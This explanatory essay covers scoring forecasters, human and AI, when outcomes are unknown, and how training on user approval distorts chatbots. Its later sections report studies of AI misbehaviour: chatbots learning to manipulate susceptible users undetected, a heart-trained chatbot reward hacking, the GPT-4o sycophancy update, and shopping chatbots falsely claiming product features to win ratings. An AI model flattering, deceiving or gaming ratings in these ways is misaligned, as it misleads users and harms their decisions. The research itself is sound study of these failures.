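Moving the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the final forecast is 80%, and loses 0.09 if it is 50%. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading whoever came last. Earlier forecasters have less influence over the final forecast, since others add new information in between. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, provided everyone starts from the same prior and the forecasters' information is independent given the outcome.

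### When the peers are copies

Language models probably don't make independent errors. Ten copies of one model that read the same news will tend to make the same mistakes, and models from different companies may share many mistakes because they learned from similar text.

Suppose all the copies give an 80% chance to events whose true chance is 50%. Under reciprocal scoring they get a perfect 0, while a rival who correctly gives 50% gets 0.09. Scored against real outcomes, the copies would average a Brier score of 0.34 and the rival 0.25. Surrogate scoring doesn't correct the mistake, because copies that always give the same answers appear to have an error rate of zero. In a self-resolving market, the first copy to move the price from 50% to 80% earns 0.19 if the others then repeat its forecast. If the market paid according to real outcomes, that copy would lose 0.22 on average.

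If outcomes are expensive but obtainable, the scorer can do better by resolving a few questions chosen at random. Lehmann notes that a proper score stays proper when each forecast has only some chance of being scored. An organiser with forecasts on ten scientific studies could repeat one, as long as the forecasters didn't know in advance which.

### Turning contradictions into betting losses

A scorer can also check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. If someone bets at probabilities that break such rules, an opponent can choose bets that make them lose money whatever happens.

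Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a party will win an election and a 60% chance that it won't. At those odds, the model would pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if the party wins and $0.60 for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A trader who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the result.

Conditional probabilities can hide a subtler contradiction. If a model gives the party a 50% chance of winning, and a 60% chance that taxes will rise if it wins, then the chance of both must be 30%. Suppose the model gives 20%. A trader can make three bets at the model's odds:

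| Trader's bet | Party loses | Party wins, taxes don't rise | Party wins, taxes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket on both events for $0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | +$0.80 |
| Sell a ticket on taxes rising for $0.60, with a refund if the party loses | 0 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Sell 0.6 of a ticket on the party winning, at $0.50 per ticket | +$0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

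The guaranteed profit, $0.10, is the gap between the 30% that the first two probabilities imply and the 20% that the model gave.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency in a similar way, but use a market in which profits depend on the logarithm of the price. For forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the trader's guaranteed profit is

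−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Forecasts of 50% and 60% that should add up to 100% score about 0.01, the paper's threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points off, but they score 0.057 because the measure, like the log score, is stricter near 0% and 100%.

One study applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built from eight language models, then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score on questions that had since resolved. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

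| Measure | Correlation on questions from forecasting platforms | Correlation on questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check, as in the tax example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded question | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chance of either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on college-level exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

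The conditional check did remarkably well, but its correlation with Brier scores may partly reflect general ability. Stronger models tend to be better at everything, so even an exam with no forecasting in it (last row) partly predicts their Brier scores. The models date from 2024, and the correlation could be much weaker among today's best forecasters, which differ less in general ability.

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation and rewording. It fails the conditional check, because it should give 25% (50% of 50%) to both events happening. This may be one reason that check was more informative. But no set of consistency checks can prove that a forecaster is accurate. If a model gives 90% to the party that will probably lose and 10% to its opponent, its forecasts are still consistent.

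Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by replacing its contradictory answers with the nearest consistent ones. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used to correct it, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its Brier score reliably improved. Training a model to pass these checks might therefore make it more consistent without making it more accurate, and the checks would then no longer be a useful guide to its accuracy.

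### Worlds that can be replayed

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests language models on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A model reads a report on the first 60 turns and forecasts events 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The computer then plays on and scores the forecasts immediately. Unlike real events, the game can be replayed, and no news article or market price can reveal its outcome.

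If the computer played on 100 times from the same saved position, with different random numbers, and the event happened 70 times, the scorer could use 70% as the target. This target would be an unbiased proxy with variance q(1 − q)/100, where q is the event's true probability from that position. Telling a forecast of 70% from one of 80% would then take about seven questions instead of 660, although the computer would still play about 660 games. The current release scores each forecast against a single game, and Lee and colleagues propose repeated games as a next step.

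Replaying a game also lets researchers score forecasts of cause and effect. Real outcomes can mislead about these, because governments may impose mask mandates when deaths are rising, so deaths can be higher where there is a mandate even if it saves lives. In Freeciv, the researchers can copy a saved game, change one thing and play on. In small trials, they gave a civilisation 500 extra gold or turned it into a republic. Telling nine models about the change moved their forecasts slightly closer to what happened. But when the researchers told another model, Claude Opus 4.5, about the change to a republic, its Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360. A meaningless condition left its score almost unchanged, so the worse score came from how the model responded to the news about the republic.

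Disasters can be far more common in simulations than in the real world. In one analysis of models' forecasts of civilisations' treasuries, the treasury fell below the forecast 10th percentile about half the time, rather than 10% of the time, in the forecasts that looked furthest ahead.

It is less certain that forecasting skill in Freeciv carries over to real events. Across 30 models, the correlation between rankings in the game and on ForecastBench's real questions was 0.63 for the shortest forecasts and 0.43 overall. The game rankings had a similar correlation, 0.48, with a general index of AI ability, so they may partly reflect general ability. The game's computer opponents also follow fixed rules, while human rivals adapt. The nine models in the main comparison, all from 2025, had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, while answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. They almost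 always answered questions about the current position correctly, so their difficulty was with forecasting, not reading the report.

### Which substitutes can be checked later

Once a question resolves, the scorer can check whether the proxy score ranked forecasters correctly. A company can record how each version of its model scored against market prices, then score the same forecasts against the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers will be able to compare forecasters' results on those checks with their Brier scores. For a forecast about 2040, the company could test reciprocal scoring on questions that resolve this month, but it would have to assume that a method that works over four weeks also works over fourteen years.

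Some conditional forecasts can never be checked against an outcome. If a party loses an election, nobody finds out whether taxes would have risen had it won. Nobody can observe how many Americans would have died in 2020 under a national mask mandate, because none took effect. Karger and colleagues could only compare their forecasters' ranking of policies with later research. That research supported the low ranking of bans on large gatherings, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The game Freeciv does provide answers to questions of this kind, but only about events in the game. Researchers can check whether success at forecasting the game predicts success on ordinary real-world questions, but they have few real-world answers about cause and effect for the same comparison.

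Disasters can also remove the means of scoring. In Lehmann's example, an adviser forecasts a firm's risk of bankruptcy, and the firm will pay for accuracy at the end of the quarter. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser does best by forecasting a 0% risk. Paying immediately, based on a proxy score, removes that incentive. But if the disaster would also destroy the records, the only outcomes left for checking the proxy would come from cases where the disaster didn't happen.

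## How people rate a forecaster once they know what happened

Most users judge a forecaster by comparing what they roughly remember it saying with what happened, without calculating a Brier score. Suppose that the credit they give it equals the probability it gave to what happened. This credit is one minus the absolute error, so, like absolute error, it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster that believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% gets an average credit of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but it would get 0.70 by reporting 100%. Each percentage point added to the report gains a point of credit 70% of the time and loses one 30% of the time, so reporting 100% maximizes average credit.

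Users could give credit differently. Let f(p) be the credit for having given probability p to what happened. If f rises more slowly as p increases, an honest report earns the most expected credit exactly when

f′(1 − q) / f′(q) = q / (1 − q)

for every belief q. The left side compares what one more point of probability costs after a miss with what it earns after a hit. At 70% the cost must be 7/3 times the gain, at 90% it must be nine times, and at 99% it must be 99 times. The Brier and log scores both meet this condition. Users would meet it only if they became much less forgiving of a miss as the forecaster's confidence rose. They would also have to wait for the outcome, because a user who is impressed by confidence and rates the forecast at once imposes no cost at all.

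### Two advisers and 24 stocks

Yates, Price and colleagues (1996), in *Good probabilistic forecasters*, proposed that people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgements. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested this in three experiments. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. A 2001 Wake Forest University press release about Stone's adviser experiments mentions 24 stocks and reports that two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

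Price and Stone attribute this to a "confidence heuristic", by which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is more often on the right side of 50%. In their third experiment, an adviser's confidence affected how many correct calls the students thought that adviser had made.

The small number of stocks may not explain the result, because a short record needn't favour the overconfident adviser. Suppose 24 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and one adviser always says 70% while the other always says 90%. Brier scores would put the calibrated adviser ahead about 89% of the time. Giving credit in proportion to the probability each adviser gave to what happened would put the overconfident adviser ahead about 97% of the time, because 90% gets more credit whenever over half the events happen. Under this second method, a longer record makes the overconfident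 adviser even more likely to come out ahead.

Repeated feedback doesn't necessarily correct people's opinions of a forecaster. In three studies reported in *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), participants watched advisers predict a stock's performance and repeatedly learned whether the advisers were right. The participants still overestimated the advisers' accuracy and bet on their predictions more than their record justified.

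High confidence may impress some people less than others. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy effortful thinking are more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Being reflective isn't quite the same as enjoying effortful thinking, so the findings may not contradict each other, but it would be rash to assume that a thoughtful audience removes the incentive to exaggerate.

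### When the wording matches the outcome

A forecaster can state the same forecast as the probability that an event will happen or that it won't, and the choice changes people's ratings of the forecaster but not its score. In the first of seven experiments on this effect, 112 Americans read about a student who had predicted a college football game. Some read that the student gave University B a 30% chance of winning, and others that the student gave University A a 70% chance. University B won. Both versions imply a 30% chance of that result, so both have a Brier score of 0.49.

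| Forecast, before B won | Called the forecast wrong | Average accuracy rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| B has a 30% chance of winning | 21% | 4.91 |
| A has a 70% chance of winning | 52% | 3.34 |

Students in Beijing gave similar accuracy ratings, and the effect reappeared with forecasts of a national election and of a vote on student bus passes. One explanation is that people keep only the gist of a forecast. They reduce "B has a 30% chance" to "B might win" and "A has a 70% chance" to "A might win", and only the first fits B's win.

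A forecaster can get better ratings by always naming the likelier result. For an event with a 70% chance, its wording will then match the outcome 70% of the time instead of 30%. This isn't dishonest, but it doesn't improve the forecasts.

Words such as "unlikely" affect ratings more than numbers do. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants, people imagined acting on a financial adviser's forecast about whether a stock would rise substantially. Some advisers said "likely" or "unlikely", and others gave a percentage, which was 20% or 70% in the first experiment and 25% or 75% in the second. Participants then learned what the stock did and rated the adviser's credibility. Although they saw only one outcome, the gaps in their ratings were large. Advisers on the right side of 50% averaged 6.97 in the first experiment and 5.50 in the second, while those on the wrong side averaged 3.92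 and 2.61.

When the stock rose after a low forecast, advisers who had said "unlikely" lost more credibility than those who had given a number, but they gained more when it didn't rise. For high forecasts, using words or numbers made no difference. Low forecasts probably differ because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while a 25% chance could be a reason to buy or not to. In the second experiment, credibility depended on how clear this implied advice was and whether it turned out well. With these accounted for, the size of the numerical error explained no further differences in credibility.

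That last result is weaker than it looks. An adviser who gave a number in the second experiment could be off by only 25 or 75 points, depending on which side of 50% the forecast fell. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would judge a miss at 90% differently from a miss at 60%, and the incentive to exaggerate depends on whether they would.

Forecasters of quantities may be tempted to give wide ranges, because people can rate these as more correct once they know the outcome. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 people about two geologists who had forecast how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 kilometres, and the other a 90% chance of 2 to 9 kilometres. Both forecasts could describe the same bell-shaped distribution, so neither geologist necessarily knew more. Depending on the version people read, the water then reached 2,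 3, 8 or 9 kilometres, all outside the narrow range but within the wide one. On a seven-point scale of correctness, people gave the wide range an average of 6.06 and the narrow one 3.17.

In another of their experiments, which gave no probabilities, about 87% of participants thought before the event that the geologist with the narrower range used the more advanced model. After the event, they rated the wider range as more correct. A forecaster who wants approval would therefore give narrow ranges to people who judge immediately and wide ranges to people who wait for the outcome.

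### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) provides the best evidence that advisers can be honest without being penalized for it. It reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast and rated the advice. Many of the events were basketball or baseball games to be played that day. The advice came from well-calibrated betting markets, but the researchers varied how certain it was and how confident the adviser sounded.

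People rated advisers lower for beginning with "I am not sure, but", though they did not rate advice lower for containing a probability or a range. A blog post by an economist, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results. Participants preferred "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" to a flat statement that the Cubs would win. They rated "I am X% confident" the same as a flat prediction, and disliked only "probably". More than 80% chose an adviser who gave an approximate percentage over one who made a flat prediction, whichever adviser came first.

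These results can be consistent with Price and Stone's because the two sets of experiments compared different things. Gaertig and Simmons compared a probability with a flat prediction, whereas Price and Stone compared two advisers who both gave probabilities, one of whom gave more extreme ones. People may well prefer "57%" to "will win" and still prefer "90%" to "57%". Gaertig and Simmons also found a stronger preference for uncertain advice when the stated probability was larger, which fits this explanation. If people have both preferences, an adviser seeking approval would give a percentage but inflate it.

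The participants also knew different things about the advisers. In the sports studies, participants were told each piece of advice came from a different person, and they rated it before the game. No adviser had a record, so participants couldn't notice that one was always more extreme than another, and no adviser had yet been wrong. These studies show that people accept uncertainty when they receive a forecast, but not how they would treat a 57% forecast after the Cubs lost.

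Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, partly filled this gap with 12 more studies and 17,615 participants. People forecast a quantity, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points. In most of the studies, they chose which forecast to submit and earned more if it was accurate. In all but one study, adding the range made people at least slightly more likely to follow the advice, typically by about 3 percentage points.

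In three of the baseball studies, some participants first saw the adviser's forecasts for 15 earlier games alongside the results. The effect of adding a range didn't depend on whether they had seen this record. This is good evidence that an adviser can admit uncertainty to people who know its past results. But Gaertig and Simmons based the ranges on real data and never compared an adviser with honest ranges to one whose ranges were too narrow, so their studies don't show how people rate an overconfident adviser after seeing its misses.

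### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied advisers' confidence and accuracy independently. In their first study, 184 people estimated the weights of strangers from photographs. For each of the first five photographs, an adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95% for some advisers and 30% for others. Each adviser was either right all five times or wrong all five times, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph. A second study, with 377 people, included a similar condition. The table gives average credibility ratings on a five-point scale.

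| | Confident, right | Cautious, right | Confident, wrong | Cautious, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 4.00 | 3.67 | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Second study, outcomes shown free | 4.41 | 4.27 | 2.39 | 2.98 |

In the first study, confidence raised an adviser's rating by 0.33 if the adviser was right and lowered it by 0.61 if the adviser was wrong. If the effect on a mixed record were the average of these two, weighted by how often the adviser was right, confidence would raise the rating only of an adviser who was right more than 65% of the time (0.61 / (0.33 + 0.61)). That is close to the break-even point under the Brier score, where a report of 95% beats one of 30% when the true probability is above 62.5%. If credit were proportional to the probability given to the actual outcome, the break-even point would be 50%. In the second study it was about 81%, so raters penalized unjustified confidence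 even more than the Brier score would.

These break-even points are rough, because no participant saw a mixed record and the gain from confidence in the second study was not statistically significant. Still, ordinary people came fairly close to meeting the condition for honesty when outcomes were immediate, free and impossible to miss.

The pattern disappeared among participants in the second study who never learned whether the adviser was right. They rated confident advisers higher than cautious ones, 3.54 against 3.20, and moved their own estimates 93% of the way to a confident adviser's figure, compared with 60% for a cautious one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to either measure.

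Other participants could give up one ticket in the prize lottery per photograph to learn whether the adviser was right. Of those with a cautious adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check the advice, as well as making it more persuasive. Sah and colleagues suspect that people rely on the confidence heuristic when working out an adviser's calibration takes effort, which may also help to explain Price and Stone's results.

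### Confident and hedged answers from AI

Experiments with language models also show that how people rate a model depends heavily on whether they see the outcome. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI. In the third experiment, the model argued for the right answer to all four opening questions with some of the 420 participants, and for the wrong answer to all four with the rest. On the fifth question, it always argued for a wrong answer against a student who had been right, with an average confidence of 95%.

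| Students who adopted the model's wrong answer after a conversation | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Saw no correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row is not statistically significant, so students who were not shown the correct answers apparently learned nothing useful about the model's reliability. Even seeing the correct answers had a limited effect when students were less sure of themselves. In the first experiment, the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about, and 61% still sided with a model they had just seen fail four times. Trust generally started high and fell when students saw errors.

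Jones and colleagues varied the model's accuracy, not its stated confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) examined confident misses by having people bet small sums on whether an AI system's answers were correct. When the system was confidently wrong about one type of question, people trusted it less overall, and even less on questions of that type. A confident miss can therefore reduce trust in answers that are reliable.

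People rarely notice poor calibration without help, however. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants without help trusted the confidence scores of an overconfident system and an underconfident one almost equally, with average ratings of 4.92 and 4.91. Among participants who received help in judging calibration, the averages were 4.18 and 4.26. They noticed both faults, and the underconfident system lost about as much trust as the overconfident one.

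The distinction between unsure advisers and uncertain advice may apply to chatbots too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) treats it as well established that words like "might" and "perhaps" lower trust, while "definitely" raises it even for wrong answers. Yet *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that reliable confidence estimates increase both trust and accuracy. Both could be true if users dislike vague hedging but value a figure they can use. General warnings are less useful. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about risk reduced people's trust in a language model's health information, but not their confidence in their own decisions about whether to rely on it.

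Displaying uncertainty can also discourage checking, much as confidence did in the photograph experiment. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertain parts of a model's answer. Marks on words or word fragments made people agree with the model more often. Marks on the relations between parts of the answer made people follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, but didn't make them agree with the model more often.

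For a chatbot's forecasts, the timing of the rating may matter most. A user who asks about next year's election can press the thumbs-up button today, so the developer collects ratings before the outcome is known, when raters rewarded confidence but not accuracy. Training on those ratings would reward a model for sounding sure.

### Too much rain in the forecast

People who use weather forecasts learn the outcome every day, but they don't mind all errors equally. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that for many years, when the Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The channel exaggerated the chance deliberately, because people blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat an unexpectedly dry day as good luck.

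For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5% and wants the best weighted Brier score to report 20%, complaints would have to make errors on wet days count 4.75 times as much as errors on dry days. The same weights would turn a belief of 70% into a report of about 92%. Complaints about unexpected rain therefore push both low and high forecasts up, which looks like caution when rain is unlikely and overconfidence when it is likely. A score that gave credit in proportion to the probability assigned to the actual outcome would instead push the 5% forecast down to zero.

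A user who believed the broadcaster's 20% forecasts, and called off a picnic whenever the chance of rain was above 15%, would cancel twenty picnics to avoid one wet day.

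## Training a model on user approval

The Weather Channel chose to exaggerate the chance of rain. A language model can pick up a similar habit without anyone choosing it, if its developer trains it on people's ratings. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People rate answers. Paid raters usually see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, while users of a deployed chatbot might press a thumbs-up button.
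2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model assigns rewards r_A and r_B to answers A and B, the standard formula for the chance that a rater picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). The developer adjusts the reward model until this formula gets the best log score on the raters' actual choices. The reward model is therefore a forecaster of raters' choices, trained with a strictly proper scoring rule. If the chatbot says there is a 70% chance of rain, none of the three steps depends on whether it rains.

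The third step can turn a slight preference among raters into an answer the chatbot gives almost every time. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, with strength β, for moving away from the original chatbot. The best balance between reward and penalty comes from multiplying each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescaling so the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose the right forecast is 70%, the original chatbot answers "70%" and "90%" equally often, and raters pick "90%" in 60% of comparisons. The difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of answering "90%" by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the chatbot gives that answer 98% of the time.

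*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the preference for confidence enters in the first step, when raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over an accurate, hedged one. The essay reports no measurements of its own, but people who rated advisers before learning the outcome did favour confident ones.

Raters also reward things they don't say they care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people. On average, the raters scored the importance of factual answers at 89 out of 100. Yet their ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and the language of refusals as with text measures meant to capture the qualities they said they valued. Those measures are crude and may have missed factual accuracy that people recognised, but a reward model also has only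 the text to learn from.

### Reward models that penalise doubt

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the preference for confident answers carries over to reward models. They took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad.

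Newer reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the top model on a widely used ranking. Some answers began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others were direct. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

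Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the reward from it. They averaged h over hedged answers and over direct ones, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length one to get a direction, p. They then replaced h with h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, this removes the part of h that lies along p.

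The table shows the results of the correction for hedging and of a similar one for stated confidence. The hedging penalty is the drop, in percentage points, in how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer is hedged. The correlation is between the confidence label (low, medium or high) that earns the highest reward and whether the reward model picks the right answer.

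| Reward model | Hedging penalty, before | Hedging penalty, after | Correlation, before | Correlation, after (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

The correction removed nearly all of the hedging penalty, which had averaged 22.6 points. (A negative penalty means that hedging now helps slightly.) On an exam covering 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version almost every time, whether or not it could distinguish that answer from a wrong one. After the correction, it did so 65% of the time when it could distinguish them and 34% of the time when it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models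 stayed at 70.1%.

The results for stated confidence are less encouraging. The correlation more than doubled for two of the Skywork models, but fell by more than half for the two models that started with the highest correlations. For those two, a half-strength correction worked better than the full one. Fein and colleagues suggest that the confidence labels already contained information about correctness, and that the full correction removed some of it.

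Even a perfect correction of this kind would only stop the reward model from penalising doubt, and a forecaster still couldn't learn from the reward whether to put the chance of rain at 70% or 90%. Fein and colleagues also couldn't remove sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise get right, and the correction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right. If a user has just said that their party will win an election, a reward model with this fault could favour a forecast that gives the party a high chance of winning.

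Chatbots become less calibrated during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six recent models before and after this training, using exam questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but calibration error rose from 6 points to 19. The training includes imitating written examples as well as learning from ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise in calibration error comes from training on approval. The trained models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's improved calibration without any retraining.

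### Learning from hearts and thumbs

Paid raters see only a sample of answers, whereas a deployed chatbot's users rate its answers for free. But users differ in which answers they rate highly, and a chatbot can often infer from a conversation what kind of user it has.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users gave good ratings to answers that pleased but harmed them. The chatbots learned to recognise such users and give them harmful answers while treating everyone else normally, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Standard tests often did not detect the change. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

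This pattern would be very hard to see in a forecaster's average score. Suppose 98% of users get the correct forecast of 70% and 2% get the 95% they were hoping for. The average forecast is 70.5%, and the expected Brier score worsens only from 0.210 to 0.211. To notice the pattern, the scorer would have to compare forecasts given to different kinds of user.

Since then, companies have reported side effects with real users, mostly changes in their chatbots' general manner. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on the heart reactions users can leave on its messages. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average prediction of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate.

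Meta then trained three versions, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each but varying the weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received |
|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Both versions trained on hearts had lower helpfulness and safety scores than the baseline, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight on hearts. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and too much weight produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the reward model had forecast users' reactions very accurately. A better forecast of approval wouldn't have prevented the loss of helpfulness, because approval and helpfulness are different things.

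Training a model too hard to maximise predicted approval can even fail to increase actual approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot built for social conversation. On samples of user conversations, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. But on internal test conversations it scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time, and real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors. They now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning.

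The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

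### Letting raters see what happened

Long-term satisfaction is a better target because by then users know how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose from three options. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer had to ask about them.

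The researchers measured each customer's utility, or how well the customer did, separately from satisfaction. Utility was 0 if the customer chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option failed the requirement. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,500 when a suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.67. Satisfaction was a rating from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to between −1 and 1.

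A large language model played the customers and judged which conversation in each pair gave better service. In one condition, it judged right after the advice. In the other, it first received some simulated information about how the choice had turned out, such as whether the television met the requirement. The table shows the results for one shopping chatbot trained in each condition.

| Raters judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Utility (−1 to 1) |
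|---|---|---|
| Straight after the advice | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction and utility rose together. The restaurant and course advisers showed the same contrast.

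Liang and colleagues then tested two shopping chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Training ratings | Rating before outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people could hardly tell the good adviser from the bad one. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchase, shows how much the two advisers differed.

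An immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and the chatbot's answer can change that expectation. Suppose a television's listing doesn't mention its resolution, and one in five such televisions has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the television has 8K and the customer believes it, the immediate rating reflects an expected value of 1. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and the rating reflects a value of 0, so the lie gets the higher rating.

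If a simulator without access to the conversation determines whether the television has 8K, the false claim is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, so honesty scores higher. The claim would still be worth −0.2 if the simulator were moderately wrong and gave 8K to 40% of such televisions instead of 20%. In the shopping experiment, a much smaller simulator still produced a positive utility of 0.12.

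The protection is limited when the simulator is poor. If it simulated 60% of these televisions as having 8K, each sale would be worth 0.2, so the chatbot would gain by talking customers into buying. Bolder claims could help it do that, even though they couldn't raise the 60%.

### Why hindsight doesn't produce honest probabilities

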